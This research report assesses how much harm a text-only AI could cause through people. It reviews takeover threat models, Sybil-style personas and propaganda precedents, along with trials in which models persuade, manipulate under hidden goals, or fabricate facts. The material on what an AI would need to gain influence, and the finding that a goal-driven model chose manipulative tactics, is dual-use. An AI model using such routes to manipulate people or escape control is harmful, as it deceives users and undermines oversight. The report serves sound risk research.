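# How much harm an AI that can only communicate could do, and what it would need to pass as many people

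## What counts as an AI with no physical means, and what counts as large harm?

An AI with no physical means has no robot body and runs no machinery. It produces text, speech or other data, which changes the physical world only when a person or another system acts on it. Today's chatbots fit this description. They are built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. People who study AI risk have argued for years about whether such a system could do great harm, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what it can do besides talk.

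*Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post meant to help people answer doubters, describes the view that strong AI is not very worrying so long as nobody puts it inside a robot. The doubters argue that an AI with only the internet has few ways to affect the real world, and that it would probably not turn on the people who keep its servers and power running. The first argument is about ability and the second is about motive. Needing human engineers might give an AI a reason to hold off for as long as it needs them, but it doesn't limit what the AI could do to one person or a thousand in the meantime. The argument about ability also assumes that the AI has the whole internet, which gives it far more than words to work with.

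### A short history of the question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than any human. He sorts such systems into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, according to *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group on the book. An oracle only answers questions. A calculator is already a narrow oracle, superhuman within its field. An oracle might be a tool with no aims, or an agent that can act only by choosing its answers. An oracle with aims is the troubling case, because it could choose each answer to influence what people do after reading it.

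Bostrom also listed social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives the other five as intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. Of the six, only social manipulation can affect the world through words alone. Hacking requires a network connection, earning money requires a way to receive it, and a new technology requires someone to build it.

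In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to inferring power from intelligence. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity brought humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such gain, and he wondered whether a supercomputer might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. An elephant has a vastly bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. Davis's objection also applies to persuasion. We need evidence to know how often an AI could persuade people, even if it is much cleverer than they are.

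Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, addressed an AI's lack of a body in a 2015 post titled "No Physical Substrate, No Problem". In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), he offered two people as lower bounds on what a superintelligence could do. For persuasion he chose Hitler, who used oratory and a grasp of people's darkest prejudices to take over a continent. For programming with internet access he chose Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to a cryptography forum and became a multibillionaire. But Hitler also had a party, and later a state and an army. Nakamoto did win the trust of strangers without revealing an identity, but also released software and corresponded with other programmers for a couple of years. The coins that analysts attribute to Nakamoto have sat almost untouched, so almost none of the fortune has been spent.

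OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and chatbots now have more than a billion users. When Bostrom and Alexander wrote, the general-purpose oracle was still hypothetical, and it was natural to picture a sealed machine questioned by a few careful experts. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe how OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, partly to replace it with one that flattered people less. Large numbers of users demanded it back, which surprised several OpenAI researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares say the model flattered people by reflex and was not trying to win supporters. The episode is therefore evidence that a chatbot can acquire many defenders, but not that one has ever planned to.

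### Three levels of access

Suppose someone has bought a second-hand sofa and has to get it across town.

An *answer-only system* answers, in text or speech, only people who ask it something, and has no tools or accounts. If someone buying a sofa asks, it can explain how to turn the sofa in a tight stairwell, estimate what size of van to hire, and draft a message asking a strong friend for help. The buyer has to send the message, and the system gets the friend's reply only if the buyer passes it on.

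A *messaging system* can also start conversations with people who did not seek it out, but can do nothing else online. It can write to the friend directly, try a second friend when the first one makes excuses, and ask a neighbour to lend a van. It cannot hire a van itself, because that takes an account and a payment, so it would have to persuade someone else to do it.

An *online agent* can use the internet as a remote worker does, with accounts, payments and software tools. It can compare removal firms, book one, pay the deposit and change the date. It could do this in the name of a customer who does not exist, but it would still need people to carry the furniture.

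The levels describe the access a system starts with, but people can give it more. Someone who pastes a chatbot's text into fifty emails gives it roughly the reach of a messaging system. Someone who enters whatever it recommends on their bank's website gives it something like the powers of an online agent. The distinction is still worth keeping because this extra access lasts only as long as the person cooperates. Commercial products also blur the levels, since the same chatbot may only answer in one setting but browse, buy and run programs in another. The level that applies to any piece of evidence therefore depends on what the system could do at the time.

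"Purely conversational" fits answer-only systems and messaging systems, but many arguments about bodiless AI concern online agents. By June 2014, the forum thread *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* was collecting ways for an AI to go from "an internet-connected computer" to control of substantial physical resources, using technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years. Partial suggestions were welcome, such as taking control of a self-driving car over the internet. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky likewise describes a huge population of AIs working "just by using the Internet". Sceptics such as Maciej Cegłowski, in his talk *Superintelligence*, dispute the argument's earlier premises about intelligence.

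Yudkowsky and Soares partly separate the cases. They write that an AI that can interact with users or the wider internet could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, while one that can use the internet directly could do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer. But only the online agent could pay, since an answer-only system has no money, and blackmail is hard for a system that can contact only the person using it. That leaves tricking and asking. They also compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison rightly shows that a person can direct violence without being present, but it is weaker in another respect, because a jailed boss starts out with loyal subordinates and a reputation, which a new chatbot has to acquire.

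Whether an AI could pass as many people also depends on its access. A *persona* is a single apparent person, with a name, history, style and accounts, that an AI or a human operator presents to others. An answer-only system can write the lines for a thousand personas, but somebody else has to open the accounts and post. An online agent might do all of this itself. In a *Sybil attack*, one actor poses as many independent participants to distort a vote, a reputation system or an apparent consensus. An agent that used a dozen personas to praise the same removal firm would be carrying out a small Sybil attack. An *influence operation* is an organised effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it, with or without fake people. The main obstacle to both is the *identity check*, meaning any test an account holder must pass, from a phone code to the document checks that banks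 call "know your customer". Some researchers want to add *proof of personhood*, a credential showing that an account belongs to one real person, ideally without revealing which person.

### From message to physical effect

Yudkowsky and Soares mention an LLM that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. The case is useful because it is trivial enough that every step is visible. People read a message announcing a parade, believed it, and decided to go, and the physical effect was a crowd in a street. Any harm that an AI does through people must follow the same steps, from a message to a belief or decision, then to a human act, and then to a physical effect.

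Each link between a message and harm can break. The message may never arrive because nobody asked for it, the developer trained the model to refuse, or a spam filter or moderator caught it. The reader may not believe it, or may check it with someone who knows better. People who do believe it often do nothing, since acting takes effort or money or risks prison, and many who intend to act change their minds by the next day. Even when someone acts, the attempt can fail because a door is locked, a payment needs a second signature, a recipe does not work, or the police arrive.

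A rough calculation shows how the links combine:

expected physical effects = people reached × share who come to believe or decide × share of those who act × share of acts that succeed

Suppose, using invented figures, that a message reaches a million people, one in a hundred believes it, one in a hundred believers acts on it, and one act in ten succeeds. The result is ten physical effects. Raising any one share tenfold raises the result tenfold, and if any figure is zero, the result is zero. In practice, the steps are less independent than this. A system in a long conversation can answer the doubts that would have stopped someone from acting, and a believer who talks to friends adds to the number reached.

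Studies of persuasion mostly measure how much messages change beliefs. They usually report a *percentage-point effect*, the difference on a scale from 0 to 100 between people who received the message and people who didn't. If 45 per cent of people who talked to a chatbot support a policy, compared with 40 per cent of people who didn't, the effect is five points. This doesn't measure how many of the extra supporters would act on their view.

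A large harm can come from very many people each doing something small, or from one person who can do something large, such as a bank official or a laboratory technician. The second route often involves *social engineering*, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access, money or information. Anyone who carries out a physical or legal step for the AI is a *human intermediary*, whether or not they know who they are working for.

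Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a case where the AI barely has to persuade anyone to believe it. Researchers seal a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. This is about as strict an answer-only system as anyone could build. Then they ask it for a cancer cure, the sort of thing they built it to provide. If they use the answer, they will mass-produce a chemical the AI chose and inject it into millions of people. If they never use its answers, the machine is "possibly safe but definitely useless". His point stands, but an attack of this kind could still fail. Someone has to synthesise the drug, and it would go through animal studies and clinical trials before millions of people received it. The AI would have to design a drug whose harm those tests miss, which is far harder than being believed.

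Sometimes the recipient of a message is another piece of software, so no person has to believe it. Robots leave even fewer steps between an AI and the harm it causes. Benjamin Alt, Laurie Burns-Mill and Andrew Nelson regard direct interaction with the environment as the most dangerous property of advanced robots, because it often makes the consequences irreversible. When an AI works through people, there is usually at least one person who could still stop.

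### Who chose the goal

Alexander's imagined sceptic says that if an enemy government used a superintelligence to invent superweapons, the problem would be the government and not the AI. This is a case of misuse, in which a person wants to cause harm and the AI helps. Misuse is usually measured by *uplift*, which is how much the AI's help increases a person's ability to do something. A chatbot gives a fraudster some uplift if it improves the fraudster's letters, but none if the fraudster could have written the same letters unaided, however many the chatbot produced.

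An AI pursuing harm itself would need a goal, the persistence to follow it over weeks, a bank account and a way to act physically, all of which a human fraudster already has. A successful crime with AI help can therefore be good evidence of how well AI-written words work on victims, but weak evidence that an AI would attempt the crime or could finish it alone. Experiments need similar care, because when researchers instruct a model to talk volunteers into something, a person has chosen the goal, even if the model writes every word.

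Many cases fall between a fraudster using a chatbot and an AI that sets out to harm someone. The Halloween parade could draw a crowd without anyone wanting it to. An AI might also choose harmful means to a goal that a person gave it. For example, an online agent told to raise money for a charity might decide by itself to lie to donors. That would be better evidence of how an AI itself behaves than a fraudster's chatbot is.

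### A scale of harm

This report uses its own three-band scale of harm rather than a standard one. The lowest band is harm to individuals, who may lose their savings, be physically harmed, or die. The middle band starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in losses. The highest band is millions of deaths or the loss of human control, meaning that people can no longer correct, replace or shut down the AI systems that make the important decisions.

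Some events will fall into the wide gaps between the bands. A poisoning that killed eighty people would be far worse than most harms to individuals but would still fall short of the middle band. Small harms can also add up. If one system, or one group using it, cheated a million people out of two thousand dollars each, the total would be two billion dollars, which belongs in the middle band. Unrelated frauds by unrelated people do not add up in the same way, because stopping one would leave the rest in place.

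Loss of control is in the same band as millions of deaths because it could be as hard to reverse, but it need not begin with any deaths. Officials and managers could bring it about through a long series of decisions to leave a system running, each believing this was sensible.

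## How much harm have words alone done before AI?

Propagandists and hoaxers have always depended on other people to act physically, as an AI without a body would. Their record gives a rough idea of how much harm words can cause. However, none of these cases involved an AI, and most of the speakers had resources besides words.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide against the Tutsi minority that killed between half a million and a million people. Militias and soldiers did most of the killing, but hundreds of thousands of civilians joined in, mainly with machetes and clubs. Many of them listened to RTLM (Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines), a station that Hutu hard-liners had launched the year before and made popular with music, phone-in shows and gossip. During the genocide, its presenters called for the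 extermination of the Tutsi, named people as enemies and sometimes told listeners where to find them.

It is hard to tell what the broadcasts added, because a village that tuned in eagerly might have been violent anyway. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills to get around this problem. RTLM had one transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a weaker one in the capital, Kigali. A hill could block the signal to one village while a neighbouring village received it clearly. Yanagizawa-Drott predicted reception for every 90-metre square of the country, using software that broadcast engineers rely on. He then compared villages within the same commune (a local district), adjusting for altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill blocked the signal, which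 is close to random.

He measured violence by counting the people each village's community court later prosecuted. The courts brought about 77,000 prosecutions for organised crimes, which he calls militia violence, and 433,000 for violence by individuals outside the militias.

Going from no RTLM coverage to full coverage raised participation by 62 to 69 per cent. Few villages had close to full coverage, so the national effect was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM led 51,000 people to take part, about 10 per cent of all participants. The estimated share was 29 per cent for militia violence and 6.5 per cent for individual violence. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a national station with much less extreme content, made no detectable difference, so radio access alone does not explain the result.

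Much of the militia effect appeared in places the signal did not reach. Of roughly 22,000 extra militia participants, he attributes only 6,000 to reception in their own village and 16,000 to reception in other villages within ten kilometres. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts stirred up some local leaders and young toughs, who then went from place to place recruiting other men face to face. The radio could therefore have a large effect by persuading only a few people, as long as they could recruit many others.

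If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, the station caused about 50,000 deaths. Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative, but a toll of that size would fall in the middle band of harm.

The most detailed challenge is Danning's *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), written while he worked for an American free-speech organisation. He points out that reception is not the same as listening. About a third of Rwandan households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only a fifth of the population had a signal. People in Zambia and Kenya took radios to the fields and listened together in bars and markets, and Rwandans had similar habits. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told the neighbours what he had heard.

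However, if people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, villages with good and poor reception would differ less than they should, and the measured effect would usually be too small. Another of Danning's points is more serious. Terrain may have influenced both the predicted signal and where people chose to live, in which case the errors would not be random and could bias the estimate in either direction.

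Danning also tested the statistical model on villages it had not been fitted to. For a random pair of villages, the model identified the more violent one 64.4 per cent of the time when it included radio reception and 64.5 per cent when it did not. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 10 per cent figure, but it does not refute the original finding, because radio could cause a modest amount of violence without helping much to rank villages. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm also found no significant link between radio coverage and killing when she compared whole communes, although in earlier work she had found that violence began sooner where coverage was better.

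Scholars who interviewed the killers tend to give radio a smaller role. Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, questions how Rwanda became the textbook case of hate speech sparking genocide. He interviewed 210 perpetrators, and most had joined in because local people mobilised them. He also notes that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Others still give radio a larger role, including Azam (2025), who in *The Role of Hate Speech in Inciting Genocide* treats RTLM as a powerful propaganda tool.

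The evidence suggests that the station more likely enlarged the genocide than started it. Straus argues that the messages mattered only within a wider context of violence, and Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* notes that Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot disprove this. Every village he compared was already in that context. The broadcasts told Hutus that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that anyone who refused was an accomplice of the enemy. Listeners had reason to believe both claims, because the government backed the station, and the militias and army were killing Hutus who objected. The same words would have been much less convincing from a presenter without an army's support.

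### Radio in Germany

Germany allows a different sort of test, because control of the same radio network passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis. Until 1929 the network broadcast mainly culture and education. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's interwar democracy, then added pro-government political news and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis controlled the stations. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues compared places with stronger and weaker signals through these changes (*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, 2015). They also had local figures for radio subscriptions, so they could check that places with stronger signals had more listeners, which nobody could do for Rwanda.

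Adena and colleagues estimate that the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2 per cent, without radio, which their opponents then ran. They estimate that radio raised the Nazi vote from 41.0 to 43.9 per cent in March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts. Neither effect was large enough to change which party came first. During those five weeks, the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings.

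Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Some historians have believed him, while others think his boasting misled those historians. The estimates fall between these views. A few percentage points of the vote can matter a good deal when parties are bargaining over who governs, but most of the Nazi vote had other causes.

Under the dictatorship, the broadcasts' effect depended on what listeners already thought. Elections meant little by then, so Adena and colleagues looked at deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by other Germans, and at anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. To find places with a long history of hostility, they used records of attacks on Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, and votes for extreme nationalists in 1924. Both are rough stand-ins for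 opinion in the 1930s, but they gave similar results. Radio increased denunciations and hostile letters where anti-Semitism was historically strong, but reduced them in places with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history.

People in those places may have concluded from the broadcasts that the regime was worse than they had thought. If radio had merely told people that they could harm Jews without punishment, it might have had no effect in tolerant towns, but it should not have made people there less hostile. So the broadcasts must have changed at least some listeners' minds, in one direction or the other.

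### A false tweet and a run on a bank

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies, falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. According to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), hackers had taken over the account after phishing attempts (deception by fake email or message) on the agency's network. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1 per cent. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) roughly estimated that American companies lost $180 billion in value, and attributed the fall partly to automated trading.

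AP staff issued a denial at 1:12 (Associated Press, 2013), and the White House said the president was fine. The market recovered after about five minutes according to GlobalPost's *Dow plunges after AP Twitter account hacked* (2013), or seven according to MIT Technology Review. Anyone who sold in those minutes lost money to whoever bought, but almost all of the $180 billion was recovered.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed ten years later. On 9 March 2023 its depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the collapse. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023) reports that influential people in the start-up world, who made up much of the bank's clientele, had spread alarm on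 Twitter beforehand.

The alarm had a basis, because SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities while interest rates were low, and these lose market value when rates rise. The bank also relied heavily on deposits too large for government insurance to cover. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement".

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), Cookson, Fox and colleagues tried to measure Twitter's contribution using more than five million tweets about banks. They found that banks that people had tweeted about heavily before the run suffered more during it. In the 2025 revision, they estimate that these banks' shares lost 4.3 percentage points more of their value, down from 6.6 points in the 2023 draft. Twitter exposure did the most damage at banks that already had many uninsured deposits and large losses on their securities.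 More attention on Twitter made the run worse, particularly when people retweeted widely, but a more negative tone did not.

This evidence is weaker than the Rwandan comparison, where hills affected who could receive the radio broadcasts, because nothing similar determined which banks people tweeted about. Customers who talk a lot on Twitter probably also talk a lot by phone and email, which makes Twitter's own effect hard to isolate. Share prices are also only a proxy for withdrawals, although quarterly deposit figures showed a similar pattern. Twitter probably made the episode worse across several banks, but it is still unclear how much of SVB's own collapse it caused.

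Expecting a bank run can also cause one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It holds $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans, which it could sell this week for only $70 million. Everyone gets paid if most depositors leave their money where it is. But if they all ask for it at once, the bank can raise only $90 million, and the last people in the queue lose money. A customer who thinks the bank is sound but expects the others to panic therefore does best by withdrawing before they do. Cookson and colleagues describe this as two equilibria, a good one in which depositors don't expect a run and a bad one in which they do.

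The AP tweet had no such mechanism behind it, because traders' selling could not make it true. Once reporters had established that the White House was intact, buyers had every reason to pay the old price. Nobody could issue an equivalent denial for SVB, because its losses were real and each withdrawal made it weaker. Even customers who thought the tweets exaggerated had reason to leave. Janet Yellen, then the US Treasury Secretary, said that a fast enough run spurred by social media could put a bank in danger however strong its supervision. In the end, a government guarantee protected SVB's depositors.

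### What an AI would have to obtain

In all of these cases, the speakers already had an audience. RTLM spent nine months winning listeners before the genocide began, the AP account had nearly two million followers according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, and SVB's customers followed one another. Popular chatbots also have an enormous audience, but each user has a separate conversation. This matters because people often act only if they expect others to act with them. In Rwanda, militia violence seems to have risen sharply only once a large share of a village could receive RTLM, though the estimates are imprecise. An answer-only system could tell a million customers that their bank was failing, but none of them would know that the others had heard it. A messaging system could at least tell them that others had. An online agent could post the warning publicly, but from a new account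 with no followers.

People also trusted the source, or had reason to fear those behind it. The hackers used AP's reputation by taking over its account, and an AI would need to act online or have a human accomplice to do the same. It could also earn trust slowly, as somebody did over about two years in the XZ Utils software project. RTLM's kind of authority would be much harder to get. Its threats and promises of impunity were credible because a government backed them. An AI would need officials on its side, or a very good impersonation of them, to make such promises believable.

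Existing hostility or weakness would be the easiest condition for an AI to meet, because it only has to find some. For example, American banks publish figures that show roughly how much of their funding is uninsured. The German results suggest that propaganda can backfire with the wrong audience. A radio station has to broadcast to tolerant and hateful towns alike, but a system that talks to people one at a time could learn what each person believes and avoid those it is unlikely to persuade.

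The people who heard the message could also act on it. Depositors had banking apps, traders had automated programs, and the killers in Rwanda had machetes and a government that encouraged them. Ordinary people could carry out these harms. To cause a harm that requires a laboratory or a military command, an AI would have to reach one of the few people with access to one.

People set out to cause harm in Rwanda and Germany and in the AP hack, but the run on SVB didn't require that intent, because each customer only wanted to keep their own money safe. An AI could add to such a run without intending harm, by repeating an alarming rumour to anxious depositors.

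All these cases are in the record because harm followed. A hate station whose listeners never act on its broadcasts leaves no prosecutions to count, and few researchers would think to study it. Rwanda's hills helped determine by accident which villages could receive the broadcasts, which deals with bias in the choice of villages but not in the choice of Rwanda. Danning lists several studies with different results. Crabtree and colleagues found no link between West German television and protests in East Germany, and Warren found less collective violence in African countries where more people owned radios. A review by the psychologist Hugo Mercier, which Danning also cites, found propaganda much less effective than policymakers tend to assume. Cookson and colleagues found that even during the run on SVB, people never returned to the vast majority of earlier tweets about banks.

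Under favourable conditions, then, propaganda accounted for 10 per cent of a genocide or three points in an election, and a typical attempt probably achieves far less. Nobody has counted the attempts, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Failure would matter less to an AI that could try often and with little effort than it does to a radio station, provided that the AI's failures didn't get it caught. The AP hackers lost the account within about fifteen minutes, according to ABC News Radio's *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

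## How far can an AI change what people believe?

Because of Rwanda's hills, which villages could hear RTLM was close to random. Researchers who study chatbots can randomly assign people to talk to one, so they can measure persuasion much more precisely than anyone could with radio. But they can only test fairly harmless kinds of persuasion, since no ethics committee would approve a trial of incitement to murder.

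### How a persuasion trial works

Researchers recruit several thousand people, usually through a website that pays them to take surveys, and ask how strongly they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. People in the treatment group talk to an AI told to argue for the statement. People in the control group chat about something unrelated or watch a dull video. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers may ask a third time weeks later.

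Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 in the treatment group and from 50 to 52 in the control group (these figures are invented). The persuasive effect is ten percentage points. The other two points would have appeared without any persuasion, perhaps because people had been thinking about the question in the meantime. With thousands of participants, random assignment spreads stubborn and suggestible people about evenly between the groups, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

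A ten-point effect on this kind of scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. It doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Some researchers also count how many people support a policy, which is easier to translate into votes.

In almost all of these trials the AI is an answer-only system, and the researchers choose what it should argue for.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

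For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A typical version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed to begin with. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o.

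Giving the model personal information about someone, so that it could tailor its arguments to them, added less than half a point in these trials, although many people have worried that an AI would persuade this way. Model size mattered somewhat more, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in the extra training OpenAI gave them after the main training run were 3.5 points apart.

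The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. This worked better than storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader mostly asks questions and listens. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The models became less accurate as they produced more claims. Across all the trials, automated checks rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78 per cent under other instructions but only 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about three in ten of its claims would be inaccurate.

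The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent its facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models probably make false claims because they have to keep producing evidence and run short of good evidence. This does little to protect listeners, since a false claim persuades them about as well as a true one.

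Small models that anyone can download can also persuade people, not just leading companies' best models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose a small model's replies. The small model's effect rose from about six points to nine, at least matching one of the GPT-4o versions. Someone who wanted to spread propaganda could therefore build a persuasive model without relying on a company whose models might refuse to help.

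Elections are a harder test, because voters usually have firmer opinions about candidates than about obscure policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in American, Canadian and Polish elections to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Another trial concerned a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. In all three countries, short conversations moved people towards the candidate they liked less, and by more than video advertisements usually do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which makes it harder to predict what would happen in an ordinary campaign.

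### Against debating champions

None of this shows whether an AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared several leading models with human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants talked by text, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person.

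The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, trailed the AI by 5.9 points. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, they used more facts but didn't clearly become more persuasive. None of the 275 people in the main policy trials had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average.

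Most of the gap came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. So the researchers made the AI write short messages and wait about as long as a person would before sending them. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and exactly tied with the coached debaters.

To pass as a person, an AI would have to slow down, because nobody can type 294 words in a second. Slowing down would remove most of its advantage over the best human persuaders, though participants found the slower AI more human. But an AI that matches a coached champion at human speed can still hold thousands of conversations at once.

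The comparison has limits. The participants were strangers communicating by text, and a doctor or an old friend may have more influence than any debater. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to stop people using AI-written replies, so debaters couldn't paste in prepared arguments.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the AI's lead was down to 1.5 points. Although the AI had beaten world champions, its lasting effect was small. Still, an effect that lasts ten months suggests that people hadn't simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

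### Hidden goals and manipulation

An AI can also influence people by bypassing their reasoning, for example with guilt, fear or a false deadline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants in the financial trials thought they were trying out an investment platform, but the model had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a riskier fund. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive anyone in another. The control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the trials measured the AI's effect beyond that of biased written material.

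The results varied a lot by subject. Both versions of the AI got more people than the cards did to switch their preferred fund and stake bonus money on their choice. On public policy, both changed more opinions and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but they didn't get more people to donate. On health supplements, neither got significantly more people to give up money for a trial, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. Results from India differed from the British and American ones on most measures, so results from one country may be a poor guide to another.

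In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent when they had only given it a hidden goal. The second figure is a small piece of evidence about how an AI chooses to pursue a goal, because the researchers set the goal but didn't tell the model to frighten people or make them feel guilty. More frequent manipulation didn't reliably mean more success. On public policy, the model did no better with manipulative instructions than without them.

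### From opinion to action

For an AI that depends on people to act, changing someone's opinion is only useful if somebody then does something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people acted in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using 14,779 British participants and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted participants as having signed only if they entered a name and email address on a separate website. Talking to an AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

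These effects are larger than most of the effects on opinion, but different approaches produced them. How far a version of the AI changed opinions was almost uncorrelated with how many signatures it gained. The fact-heavy approach was the best of eight at changing support for the petition and the worst at getting people to sign it. Asking people to plan exactly when they would act, or to start with a small commitment, gained more signatures, and a mixture of every technique gained the most.

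The difference probably arises because opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. An AI looking for people to act on its behalf might therefore do better to find those who half agree with it than to convert its opponents. If this explanation is right, opinion trials, which make up most of the research, are also a poor guide to how many people an AI could get to act.

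In the last of the trials against professional canvassers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to give Save the Children some or all of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had any detectable effect on what participants did with it.

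By then, the charity already had the first donation. A politician needs voters to stay persuaded until polling day, but someone who wants a single payment, signature or password needs the effect to last only a few minutes. So although fading makes AI look weak as a way to change public opinion, it would be much less of a problem for a fraudster.

The sums were small, though, and the money was a bonus people had just received. A gift of a few pence is weak evidence of what an AI could persuade someone to do with their savings, let alone at the risk of prison.

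### Why the effects shrink outside a trial

People in these trials have agreed to take part, and the researchers pay them for their attention. In ordinary life, most of them would ignore a chatbot that brought up planning law. The petition researchers doubt that anyone could easily get this kind of engagement outside a paid survey. There is little evidence on people who are unpaid and don't know they are being studied, apart from a few cases such as a covert experiment on Reddit by University of Zurich researchers.

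Trials also usually present only one side to each participant, whereas opponents in a real campaign can run chatbots too. In the American election trial, models arguing for Trump and models arguing for Harris both shifted people's views, but each participant talked to only one. Someone who talked to both might well end up close to where they began. Rivals also have months to win people back while the original effect fades.

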